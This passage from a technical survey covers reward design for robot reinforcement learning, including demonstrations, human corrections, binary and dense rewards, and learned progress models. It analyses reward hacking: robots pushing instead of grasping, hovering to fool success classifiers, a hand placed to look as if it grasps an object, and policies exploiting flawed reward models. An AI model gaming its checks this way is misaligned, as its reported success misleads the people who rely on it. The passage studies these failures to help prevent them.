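Nair and colleagues then had the arm build towers. The bottom block was already in place, so a tower of three required two pick-and-place movements. The binary reward was 1 only while every block was in position. For taller towers they also used a *step* reward, which increased by 1 for each block in place. In runs marked "with resets", some training episodes began from states in the demonstrations.

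| Tower | Reward | Demonstrations and RL | With resets | Cloning only | Relabelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | Binary | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks | Binary | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks | Binary | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4 blocks | Step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks | Step | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks | Step | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

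The figures are medians of the best success rate in each run. They come from five runs for three blocks, two for four and five blocks, and one for six, so the results for the tallest towers are tentative. The three-block result is much firmer, and it is striking because neither cloning nor relabelling exceeded 1 per cent success with three blocks.

Cloning a policy and then training it with DDPG and relabelling did no better than cloning alone. Nair and colleagues explain that the actor starts out trained but the critic does not. The critic's meaningless early estimates push the actor away from what it has learned, and the benefit of the demonstrations is lost within the first round of training. The extra loss they add keeps pulling the actor back towards what it learned from the demonstrations while the critic learns.

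The extra loss also helped the arm escape a local optimum. Without it, an arm trained with the step reward on four blocks added one block to the tower and then paused. It was earning 1 per step, which would rise to 2 if it added another block but drop to 0 if the tower fell. The Lego arm that held on to its brick also had a safe reward to lose. The demonstrations remained in the replay buffer, so the critic was trained on the higher rewards of taller towers, but the arm continued building only when the loss also pushed it to copy the demonstrator's next move.

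### Human corrections on a real arm

A simulator provides the position of every block, but on a real robot, task completion has to be judged from camera images. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier to do this for each task. Their system, HIL-SERL, crops images from cameras on the robot's wrist, beside the workspace or both, and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier labels the current images as success or failure, and the robot receives a reward only for success. In tasks that involve grasping, it also receives a small penalty for using the gripper, which discourages needless opening and closing.

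An operator controls the robot remotely to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins training with RLPD, the off-policy algorithm that Xu and colleagues also used for their potential-based reward. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstration buffer and half from the robot's own experience.

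During practice, the operator can take over at any step with a three-dimensional mouse. The program adds these corrections to both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Early in training, the operator intervenes often, sometimes for many steps at a time. Later, short corrections are enough, and the share of steps under human control eventually falls to zero. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the value estimates too high and can destabilize training.

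The trained policy for each of 12 tasks succeeded in all 100 test trials. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for 11 of the tasks and six hours for the other, fitting a timing belt. The table compares some of these policies with policies trained by imitation alone.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL | Time per success, imitation | Time per success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
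| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Assemble car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flip object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

For every task in the table except the last, the imitation policies had as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable amount of human correction. This suggests that the reward itself contributed a great deal to HIL-SERL's results. The reward also explains why HIL-SERL's policies are faster, since discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation copies the demonstrator's pace.

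A hundred successes in a hundred trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. In several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

They also repeated three of the tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any task. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48 per cent of the time at inserting the memory card and never at assembling the dashboard. Demonstrations were therefore enough to make the binary reward useful on the easiest task, but on the dashboard the robot also needed someone to help it out of situations it could not yet handle.

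### From one label to feedback at every step

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a similar combination of practice and correction to a large VLA. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, start from a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and people label each episode as a success or failure. The reward is

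$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful episode,} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed episode,} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

The return is undiscounted, so a successful episode with 200 steps left has a remaining return of −200. A failed episode also loses the large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. On successful episodes, this amounts to predicting the number of steps left.

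The predictions turn one label per episode into feedback at every step. To judge an action, the program compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next $N$ steps and the prediction after them:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 200 steps to a finished espresso. Fifty steps later, it predicts 130. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200, or 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If it has fumbled the coffee holder and the prediction is now 260, the advantage is −110. A person has labelled only the final outcome, but the program can tell roughly where the attempt went well or badly.

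The failure constant determines how the robot should trade speed against reliability. For example, if $C_{\text{fail}}$ were $1{,}000$, an action that raises the chance of failure by ten percentage points would carry the same expected penalty as 100 extra steps.

The advantage has the same form as a potential-based reward with the value function as its potential, so progress that the robot makes and then undoes cancels out. Errors in the value function's predictions can still make a poor action look good. But the function is trained on the outcomes of real attempts, and if the robot starts to fail more often, the next round of labels can correct it.

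Amin and colleagues train their model to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, adding text to the input that marks the advantage as positive or negative. They mark every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. When the robot is working, the text is always "positive", so the model produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with better results. They use the advantage this way rather than in a policy gradient because the model generates movements by a process that makes the probability of an action hard to calculate.

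Adding practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts at every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. It folded and labelled cardboard boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90 per cent of the time. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

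Human corrections account for part of these gains, but the robot also improved without them. On T-shirts and shorts, it practised alone for two rounds of 300 attempts, and successes per hour rose by half. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled by the end of the second.

In another experiment, Amin and colleagues changed the success label to correct a robot's habit of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up, always started with the shirt laid out in a way that provoked the mistake, and collected two rounds of 600 attempts. The robot then succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with no corrections or further demonstrations.

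All of this depends on a starting policy that already behaves sensibly. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy, since it finds new solutions only through the randomness in its policy and the experts' interventions.

### When the starting policy never succeeds

A simulator makes it easy to test how good the starting policy has to be. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLA OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO and a binary reward, running eight episodes from each starting scene.

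Li and colleagues made three changes to encourage exploration. They discarded groups of attempts that all had the same outcome. They raised the model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6 during practice, so that it chose its less likely actions more often. They also raised the usual limit on increases in an action's probability from 20 to 28 per cent. Each change improved the success rate on ten long LIBERO tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

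On LIBERO's long tasks, one demonstration per task was enough to train a starting policy that reinforcement learning could improve. Its success rate rose from 17.3 to 91.7 per cent, higher than the 86.5 per cent achieved by cloning 50 demonstrations per task without reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to the 50-demonstration policy raised its success rate to 98.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on five harder tasks with two simulated arms. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

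| Task | No demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move can beside pot | 0 → 0% | 9.4 → 51.6% | 28.1 → 61.2% |
| Place object to the left of another | 0 → 0% | 7.8 → 25.0% | 37.5 → 45.3% |
| Place object to the right of another | 0 → 0% | 7.8 → 27.2% | 28.7 → 37.5% |
| Place phone on stand | 0 → 0% | 10.1 → 18.8% | 17.1 → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 0 → 0% | 1.2 → 4.3% | 29.7 → 68.3% |

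Without demonstrations of the tasks, the pretrained model never succeeded, so every reward was 0 and training changed nothing. Extensive pretraining on other robots and tasks did not help, because the model showed no behaviour relevant to these tasks.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning achieves little below a threshold of initial ability. The results for the two bottles fit this conclusion. At a success rate of 1.2 per cent, only about 9 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 55 per cent at a success rate of 9.4 per cent. These figures are rough because the robot acts more randomly in training than in tests.

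The other tasks do not show a clear threshold. The policies that began with 1,000 demonstrations always finished ahead, but in three of the five tasks the weaker policies gained more percentage points. In those three, the robot had to move one object next to another, which it could do without picking anything up.

### Pushing instead of grasping

In every demonstration of moving the can beside the pot, the robot grasped the can, carried it across and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into position instead. Li and colleagues observed the same change when the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another. They named the behaviour *pushcut*, short for "push-driven shortcut".

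Li and colleagues present the push as a discovery, comparable to the new problem-solving strategies that language models sometimes develop during reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning could not have produced it. The binary reward gave pushing the same credit as grasping, whereas a dense reward that gave a point for a firm grasp would have discouraged pushing. Li and colleagues had also removed a common penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version.

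They call pushing more efficient, but their reward is no higher for a quick success than for a slow one. Pushing may have spread mainly because it failed less often, since it skips the grasp, which is often the least reliable stage. That would also help explain why the weaker policies improved so much on these three tasks.

Whether pushcut is a reward hack depends on what the designer wanted. Unlike the Lego arm that flipped its brick, the robot achieves the stated result, since the can ends up beside the pot. If the designer wanted only that, the push is a legitimate solution that the demonstrators did not use. The same push is a reward hack if the can is open and full, or if the designer wants a skill that also works when something stands in the way. The success check cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the can's final position.

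A designer could find out which skill the robot has learned by testing it in scenes where pushing and grasping lead to different results. The rim around the mark creates such a scene in the original cube task. The check could instead require the robot to lift the object at some point, but the robot might satisfy this condition in an unintended way, as the Lego arm did.

### Fooling the success check

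In pushcut, the check measures the outcome correctly but may leave out something the designer cares about. A check can also report a success that never happened. With a learned classifier, this risk is greatest when the program runs it throughout the episode. *HACTS* (2025) uses such a classifier to train a robot to close a rubbish bin. At every step, the classifier takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, and gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the bin as closed.

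If such a classifier wrongly accepts 1 per cent of images of the unfinished task and its errors are independent, an episode of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success. But consecutive images look much alike, so errors tend to cluster. This makes a false success less likely in any one episode but easier to repeat, so a robot can learn to produce it.

In the cube task, for example, suppose the classifier was trained on few pictures of the cube hovering just above the mark and misclassifies them as finished placements. The robot can reach that position at step 15 for a discounted return of 0.86, whereas placing the cube at step 20 yields 0.82. Training will therefore favour hovering, even if the robot can already place the cube. The success rate measured by the classifier will rise towards 100 per cent, so the designer will notice the problem only by watching the robot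 or using a separate test.

A success classifier's high accuracy on test images offers only limited protection against reward hacking, because those images come from an operator's movements, while training gradually shifts the policy towards whatever images earn a reward. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when they find that their classifier accepts failures or rejects successes. A natural extension is to add the policy's false successes to the classifier's training images, though training may then exploit another weakness.

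Requiring several positive images in a row would filter out brief errors, but it would not stop a robot that can hold a position that fools the classifier. A stricter threshold would miss some real successes. If the classifier recognises only half of them, a robot that succeeds in 1 attempt in 100 receives a reward in 1 attempt in 200, which matters most at the start of training. The people who label episodes for Amin and colleagues are harder to fool, but they have to judge every episode.

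Even with exact positions from the simulator, hand-written checks can accept the wrong behaviour. In one case, a humanoid passed a package-pushing test by throwing the package.

### Where dense rewards still help

A pretrained policy that often succeeds has less need of a dense reward, but the extra signal can make training faster and steadier. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, fine-tuned a VLA with PPO on a version of LIBERO that changes the camera angle and the starting positions. They divided each task into reaching, placing and leaving, and rewarded the change in the relevant distance:

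$$r_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t).$$

The distance $d$ is measured from gripper to object while the robot is reaching, and from object to destination while it is placing, in each case as a fraction of its starting value. Once the robot has released the object in the right place, the sign changes, so the robot earns reward for moving its gripper away.

Training was faster and less erratic with the dense reward than with the binary reward alone. After 100 rounds, the policies had the following success rates.

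| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 81.0% |
| Model with added spatial features, no reinforcement learning | 83.25% |
| Same model, binary reward | 77.5% |
| Same model, binary and dense rewards | 83.0% |
| Same model, both rewards and exploration noise that adapts to the scene | 83.75% |

Fine-tuning with the binary reward made the model worse, which Pan and colleagues attribute to noisy updates that overwrite what the model learned about space during pretraining. The dense reward prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on the same model without reinforcement learning. That difference, between 83.25 and 83.75 per cent, is two of the 400 episodes in each evaluation. The 5.5-point difference between the two rewards, or 22 episodes, is more substantial, but it comes from only two training runs per setting.

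These results look very different from the large gains that Li and colleagues achieved with a binary reward. Pan and colleagues started with a model that already succeeded four times out of five, so it had less room to improve. They also trained it on a small set of scenes and tested it under altered conditions, and a binary reward could easily reinforce behaviors that worked only in the training scenes.

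A dense reward has a stronger justification when the starting policy never succeeds and nobody has demonstrations. Nurtdinov, Kornaev and Maloletov (2026), in *RL-Only Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Cable-Driven Robot Embodiment*, faced this situation with a simulated robot whose gripper hangs from cables. The pretraining data for OpenVLA-OFT contained nothing like it, so the model had to learn from scratch how its commands move the gripper. The reward was

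$$r_t = w_p\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + b_s\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - w_a P(a_t),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the gripper to its target and $P(a_t)$ penalises commands close to the robot's limits. The weights $w_p$, $b_s$ and $w_a$ set the size of each term.

The robot first learned to move left, right, forward and backward on command through about 175 hours of PPO on two graphics cards. It then trained for another 170 hours with GRPO on these commands and on instructions to move to one of eight objects. Its average success rate on the four directions rose from 34.25 per cent after PPO to 53.50 per cent after GRPO. Most of the improvement came from moving left (17 to 52 per cent) and backward (15 to 48 per cent). When told to move to an object, the robot succeeded in 39 of 400 attempts. It often approached the right object and then drifted away.

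None of the commands requires the robot to pick anything up, so this task is far from manipulation. Nurtdinov and colleagues also did not train a comparison policy with a binary reward, so their study cannot show that the dense reward was necessary. The zeros in Li and colleagues' table make that plausible, though a gripper may reach a target by accident far more often than two arms complete a whole task. Nurtdinov and colleagues suggest using the controller to make demonstrations easier to collect or to provide a starting point for imitation. A dense reward would then get the robot moving sensibly, and a later stage could use a binary reward.

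### Borrowing behaviour from a model that cannot finish the task

A VLA that always fails at a task may still perform part of it well. In *jump-starting*, the VLA begins each episode and then hands control to the policy being trained. Suppose a VLA grasps the cube in 40 per cent of attempts but never gets it over the rim. An untrained policy that takes over after the grasp has a 1 in 10 chance of lifting the cube and then a 1 in 20 chance of placing it. About 1 episode in 500 then succeeds, compared with 1 in 100,000 when the untrained policy acts alone.

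As the new policy improves, the VLA can hand over earlier, until the new policy performs the whole task. The new policy learns the end of the task first and then earlier parts, much as it does with reset states, but the robot reaches each starting state by its own movements, so the method can work without a simulator. However, the new policy has to start from the states the VLA reaches. If the VLA always grips the cube in a way that makes it hard to place, the first success may still take a long time.

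Because a VLA follows written instructions, a designer can also vary its behaviour by changing the words, which is called *prompt-driven exploration*. A model that fails when told to put the cube on the mark might respond better to "pick up the cube" followed by "move the cube over the rim". Random noise mostly makes the arm less steady, whereas a different instruction can produce a different, coherent movement. If an attempt succeeds, the program can store it under the original instruction for the model to learn from. GRPO cannot use such an attempt directly, because the model chose its actions in response to different words. The model would first have to imitate the attempt or learn from it with an off-policy method.

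Jump-starting and prompt-driven exploration both need a model that already has some useful behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT had none on the two-armed tasks before it was trained on demonstrations, so neither method would probably have helped there.

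## Dense rewards produced by learned models

A pretrained language model can write a dense reward as a program, or a pretrained vision model can provide one by estimating task progress from camera images. Both approaches avoid much of the manual tuning, but the policy can still learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Reward code written by a language model

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model the source code of a simulated task and a written description of the goal. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a separate policy on each one, measures how well that policy performs the actual task, and picks the best reward function. It returns that function's code to the language model, along with statistics on how each reward term changed during training, and the language model writes the next batch.

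The program needs success rate as an outside measure because returns under different reward functions are not comparable. Under the three-term cube reward, a policy that hovers above the mark can collect more than 100 in an episode, while a perfect policy collects at most 1 under the binary reward. The hovering policy's success rate is 0, so the program drops the reward that produced it. Checking success rate catches any loophole that makes the robot fail the success test, including ones that no engineer would have foreseen.

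It cannot detect a loophole in the success test. The humanoid that threw its package had been trained with a Eureka reward and still passed the benchmark's check.

The outer check is still sparse, although it judges whole policies instead of single episodes. If every candidate fails, they all score 0. An arm that holds a charger just in front of the socket scores the same as one that never moves, so the language model has only the training statistics to work from. The 2026 system by Lee, Subramanian and colleagues adds videos of the trained robot, which make the difference obvious.

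Luck can affect the selection too. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and each produces a policy that succeeds half the time. If the program tests every policy 20 times, the best one will score about 70 per cent on average by chance alone. Extra tests take little time in simulation, but each extra candidate requires another training run. Five rounds of 16 candidates require 80 runs, and at two hours a run, a physical arm would need almost a week of continuous practice.

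Reward code also needs numerical values for the positions and contacts it uses. On real robots, these values are often noisy or missing, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Many researchers therefore train models that compute a reward directly from camera images.

### Learning progress from the order of frames

A *progress model* estimates from images how far a task has advanced. The simplest way to train one needs only videos of successful attempts. It assumes that later frames are closer to completion, so frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames gets the label

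$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

In a 40-frame video of the cube task, the fingers might close at frame 12, which is labeled 0.3, and the cube might hang over the mark at frame 36, which is labeled 0.9. The model learns to predict these labels from the images and a written instruction. Another approach, GVL, skips this training and asks a general vision-language model to estimate the progress shown in shuffled video frames.

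Time is only a rough measure of progress, because the label keeps rising even if the demonstrator pauses. The same image can also belong to different stages of a task. For example, when a robot clears several plates from a table, its empty gripper returns to the same place after every plate. Many models therefore take several recent frames as input. Robometer, a 2026 model often used as a baseline, also learns from comparisons between whole attempts, including poor ones.

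The program then has to turn the estimate into a reward. Using the estimate itself as the reward would encourage hovering, as with the hand-written rewards. The discounted change in the estimate is a potential-based reward, so even a wrong estimate leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the model is fixed and the end of each episode is handled correctly. A wrong estimate can still steer exploration towards failures that look like progress.

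Like a success classifier, a progress model can have a low average error and still be unsafe to train on, because the robot may learn to seek out the few images that the model scores too highly. Conversely, the survey points out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately.

### Wrong states that look advanced

If a model is trained only on successes, its training videos never show a cube that hangs over the mark and then falls beside it. In those videos, a cube in that position is always about to reach its goal, so the model may score it highly even when it is about to fall. An empty gripper in the same place may also score highly, because the arm's posture is typical of a nearly finished task.

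*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) measured this imbalance with two correlations, both 1 for a perfect model. The first tests whether the score rises as a task moves towards completion, and the second whether it reflects movement away from it. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, Robometer averaged 0.98 on the first and 0.61 on the second. On Meta-World, it averaged 0.77 and 0.15.

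*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used several models to score a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, and gave a reward of 1 whenever a model's estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt received 97 per cent as much reward as the successful one under GVL, 88 per cent under Robometer and 84 per cent under Robo-Dopamine. A policy trained on these rewards would gain little extra reward by finishing the fold.

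Robots were exploiting learned rewards well before these models existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The model learned a reward that made their choices likely under

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}},$$

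where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips.

In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. It learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People preferred these clips, the reward model learned to reward them, and training reinforced the behavior. Adding lines to the scene fixed the problem by making depth easier to judge.

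Unlike the error with the overrated cloth, this one came from the labels. The reward model had learned them correctly, but they were wrong because people could not see the gap between the hand and the object. More judgements from the same camera would not have helped, whereas a progress model trained without examples of a dropped cube may improve if one is added to its training data.

### Adding failures to the training data

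*DenseReward* generates failures in simulation. A motion planner divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and the program then disturbs one of these phases. It shifts the grasp target so that the fingers miss the object, switches off collision avoidance, or twists the gripper during transport so that the object falls. The progress label rises until the mistake and then declines. If the object falls when the label is at 0.6, the label drops from there, whereas a label based on time would continue towards 1.

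The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, of which 12,481 come from this procedure and the rest from other simulated and real sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 when it was trained without failures. The best competing model had an error of 0.230, but the test labels follow the definition of progress that DenseReward learned, which puts other models at a disadvantage. On real-robot videos from the DROID dataset, the error was still 0.259.

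In its LIBERO experiments, the study also trained policies with PPO, using the binary reward plus a small reward for the estimated progress after every five actions. The weights limit the progress rewards to a total of 1 per episode, the same as the reward for success. Ignoring discounting, no failed attempt can receive more reward than a successful one. If success ends the episode, however, a slow robot can receive more than a fast one. With a constant progress score of 0.9, a robot that finishes halfway through the episode receives 1.45, while one that finishes at the time limit receives 1.9. PPO performed about as well with the combined reward as with the sparse binary reward alone, or better.

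On a real arm, the researchers used DSRL, which leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns to choose the random noise from which the policy generates each movement. They added the progress score to the usual reward of −1 per decision until success. A robot hovering at a progress score of 0.9 therefore still loses 0.1 per decision, so it earns nothing by waiting. With the added score, successes rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 when stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 when putting a ball in a basket. The combined difference, 15 successes in 20 trials against 10 in 20, could easily be due to chance.

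### Comparing observed motion with expected motion

Collecting failures works only for the kinds of failure that the designer includes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train on successful behaviour alone but score the robot's movement instead of its position. An image encoder turns each camera frame into a vector. From the preceding frames and the instruction, a second model predicts how this vector would change over the next half-second of a successful attempt. The program then compares that prediction, $v$, with the change $u$ that actually occurred:

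$$r = m\cos\theta - 0.3\,(1-m),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, and $m$ is the shorter of their two lengths divided by the longer.

| Observed motion | $\cos\theta$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, half the distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, a tenth of the distance | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Right distance, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

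An arm that stalls above the mark loses reward even though the task looks far along in the image. Before training, however, the program subtracts the average score of earlier attempts and divides by the spread of those scores. If the earlier attempts averaged −0.25, the nearly motionless arm in the third row would earn a positive reward because its score is above that average.

The first test measured how well the model's scores separate successes from failures in 400 real attempts. The model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Robometer and 41 per cent for Robo-Dopamine. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A score based only on whether a human controlled the robot would reach 93 per cent, so the test does not show that the model can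 recognise a mistake.

The policy experiments provide better evidence. With Dream2Reward's reward, soft actor-critic learned from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave in simulation, with nearly perfect success in both tasks. With Robo-Dopamine's reward, it learned neither. In the microwave task, the 20 per cent of training checkpoints with the highest model reward had a true success rate of 100 per cent with Dream2Reward but only 0.5 per cent with Robo-Dopamine, so the policy trained with Robo-Dopamine was clearly reward hacking.

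The learned reward models also scored a fixed set of real attempts at four tasks, and critics were trained on the scores. A pretrained policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials when guided by Dream2Reward's critic, compared with 56 with Robometer, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 with imitation alone. The results favour Dream2Reward over the other learned rewards, but neither experiment included a sparse reward, so they do not show how well a binary signal would have worked with the same training.

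### Confidence and stages on long tasks

RARM, by Yang and colleagues, withholds the reward when it has no confident match. It compares short clips of the robot's behaviour with clips from a single successful demonstration to find the best match. The comparison model learns from ordinary videos, so it needs no robot data. A match counts as confident only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the program sets by comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 when a confident match lies further along the demonstration than any previous confident match.

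Suppose the robot's progress through the demonstration is 0.4. Its next clip looks most like the demonstration at 0.9, but the match is weak, so the robot gets no reward and its progress stays at 0.4. If the following clip confidently matches the demonstration at 0.45, the robot gets a reward of 1. It gets no reward for hovering or for repeatedly grasping and dropping the object.

The robot earns 1 for every advance, however large. A robot that passes through 20 stages of the demonstration earns 20, while one that finds a shortcut to the end may earn 1 plus the reward for success. This reward would therefore probably have discouraged the pushing that Li and colleagues' robots discovered. Yang and colleagues say that covering different ways of solving a task remains an open problem.

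Experiments on real robots compared RARM with a binary reward, using DSRL to train a pretrained VLA. The table shows successes out of 30 trials before training and after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before training | Binary | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

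On the folding task, complete folds were so rare during practice that the binary reward gave little guidance, whereas RARM could reward partial folds. Even with RARM, the robot had only 4 successes after the first 30 attempts. On the handover, the robot did much better with no progress signal than with Robometer's, which shows the risk of a poor dense reward. The main simulated comparison, on nine tasks, tested RARM only against other dense rewards.

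Long tasks are also difficult because the same image can mean different things at different stages. In *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one network estimates the stage by classifying the robot's action as one of 21 common kinds or "none of these". A second network uses this estimate to select which of its specialised parts predicts the remaining time. On videos of ten tasks, the mean squared error was 0.020 with both networks and 0.034 without the stage estimate. Robometer's error was 0.093, or 0.043 after fine-tuning on the same tasks.

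Chen and colleagues then trained policies to fold shorts and clean a whiteboard. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations scored by SARM2. It then practised for three rounds, with one of three rewards in each run. The results were as follows.

| Reward during practice | Shorts, laid flat | Shorts, crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
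| Sparse | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

The counts are small, but SARM2 came first in all three columns. Part of its advantage over the sparse reward may come from extra human information, because people adapted the model by annotating about 100 of the robot's attempts. Fine-tuned Robometer learned from the same annotations and still did worse than SARM2. The robot's learning method kept a sparse reward for each episode alongside SARM2's scores, so the experiment supports adding a good progress signal to a success signal rather than replacing the success signal.

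### Detecting success instead of measuring progress

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that vision-language models are better at answering questions about images than at producing precise progress scores. Their system, VLMeg, asks GPT-5.5 only whether the robot has completed the task.

A video model, adapted with three to five expert videos, generates a video of the task succeeding from the current starting scene. The program compares the robot's frames with the end of this video. If none is similar enough, the program counts the episode as a failure without querying GPT-5.5. Otherwise it shows GPT-5.5 the most similar frame, along with the first frame of the episode and the last frame of the generated video. In a test with images of a tap being closed, these reference images raised accuracy from 42 to 100 per cent.

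Choosing the most similar frame avoids images in which the arm hides the object, but it also selects the frame most likely to cause a false positive. If the robot places the cube and then knocks it off the mark, the selected frame may still show a success.

A success detector has the same exploration problem as any binary reward, so VLMeg adds a dense reward for following the generated video. In tests without GPT-5.5, the arm could earn a high reward by copying the expert's movements without completing the task. When the dense reward was removed instead, successes were too rare for efficient learning.

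Policies trained from scratch with VLMeg did better than those trained with five baseline reward models on 12 Meta-World tasks. None of the methods received the simulator's own success signal. Liu and colleagues did not compare VLMeg with that signal, so it is unclear how much the detector's errors reduced performance.

### Estimating the probability of success

All the models so far need someone to show or describe what success looks like. Wu and colleagues instead train a reward model, eVTA0, on the robot's own attempts, each labelled only as a success or failure. It estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far:

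$$p_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{observations up to step } t).$$

This probability equals its average value at the next step. If half of all lifts lead to success, the estimate after a lift should be 0.5, and it might later rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.1 equally often. The program can therefore train each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. If the robot drops the cube, the estimate falls because attempts with a dropped cube usually failed. The value function of π\*0.6 learns from outcomes in a similar way, but it predicts the remaining time, with a penalty for failure.

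Paying $p_t$ at every step would make it worthwhile to delay success, so Wu and colleagues use

$$r_t = p_t - 1.$$

An arm that hovers at 0.9 now loses 0.1 per step. The reward creates a different problem if a failure can end the episode early. With a 10 per cent chance of success and 40 steps left, the arm expects to lose about 36 by continuing, but it could stop the losses by knocking the cube off the table. This problem does not arise if failed episodes always run to the time limit. The paper's main theorems show that the step-by-step training recovers the correct probability under ideal conditions, but not that maximising the reward leads to the best policy.

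The estimate also depends on the policy that produced the attempts. If that policy could never complete a certain kind of grasp, the model gives that grasp a low score, even if a better policy could succeed with it. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain the model on new attempts as the policy improves.

They compared four rewards on LIBERO, using GRPO to fine-tune a pretrained VLA for 6,400 episodes. On the ten long tasks, the average success rate changed as follows.

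| Reward | Change from starting policy |
|---|---|
| Binary | −1.4 points |
| Hand-written, as for π\*0.6 | +2.2 points |
| Robometer | −13.8 points |
| eVTA0 | +10.8 points |

On the other three groups of tasks, eVTA0 raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 points. In real-robot tests, retraining both the model and the policy over several rounds raised success rates 20 to 26 points above those of the starting policies, and 8 to 12 points above those from training with a fixed eVTA0. Those tests did not include a binary reward.

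### Rewarding resemblance to earlier successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, also learn from labelled attempts, but they keep the binary reward and add a term to it:

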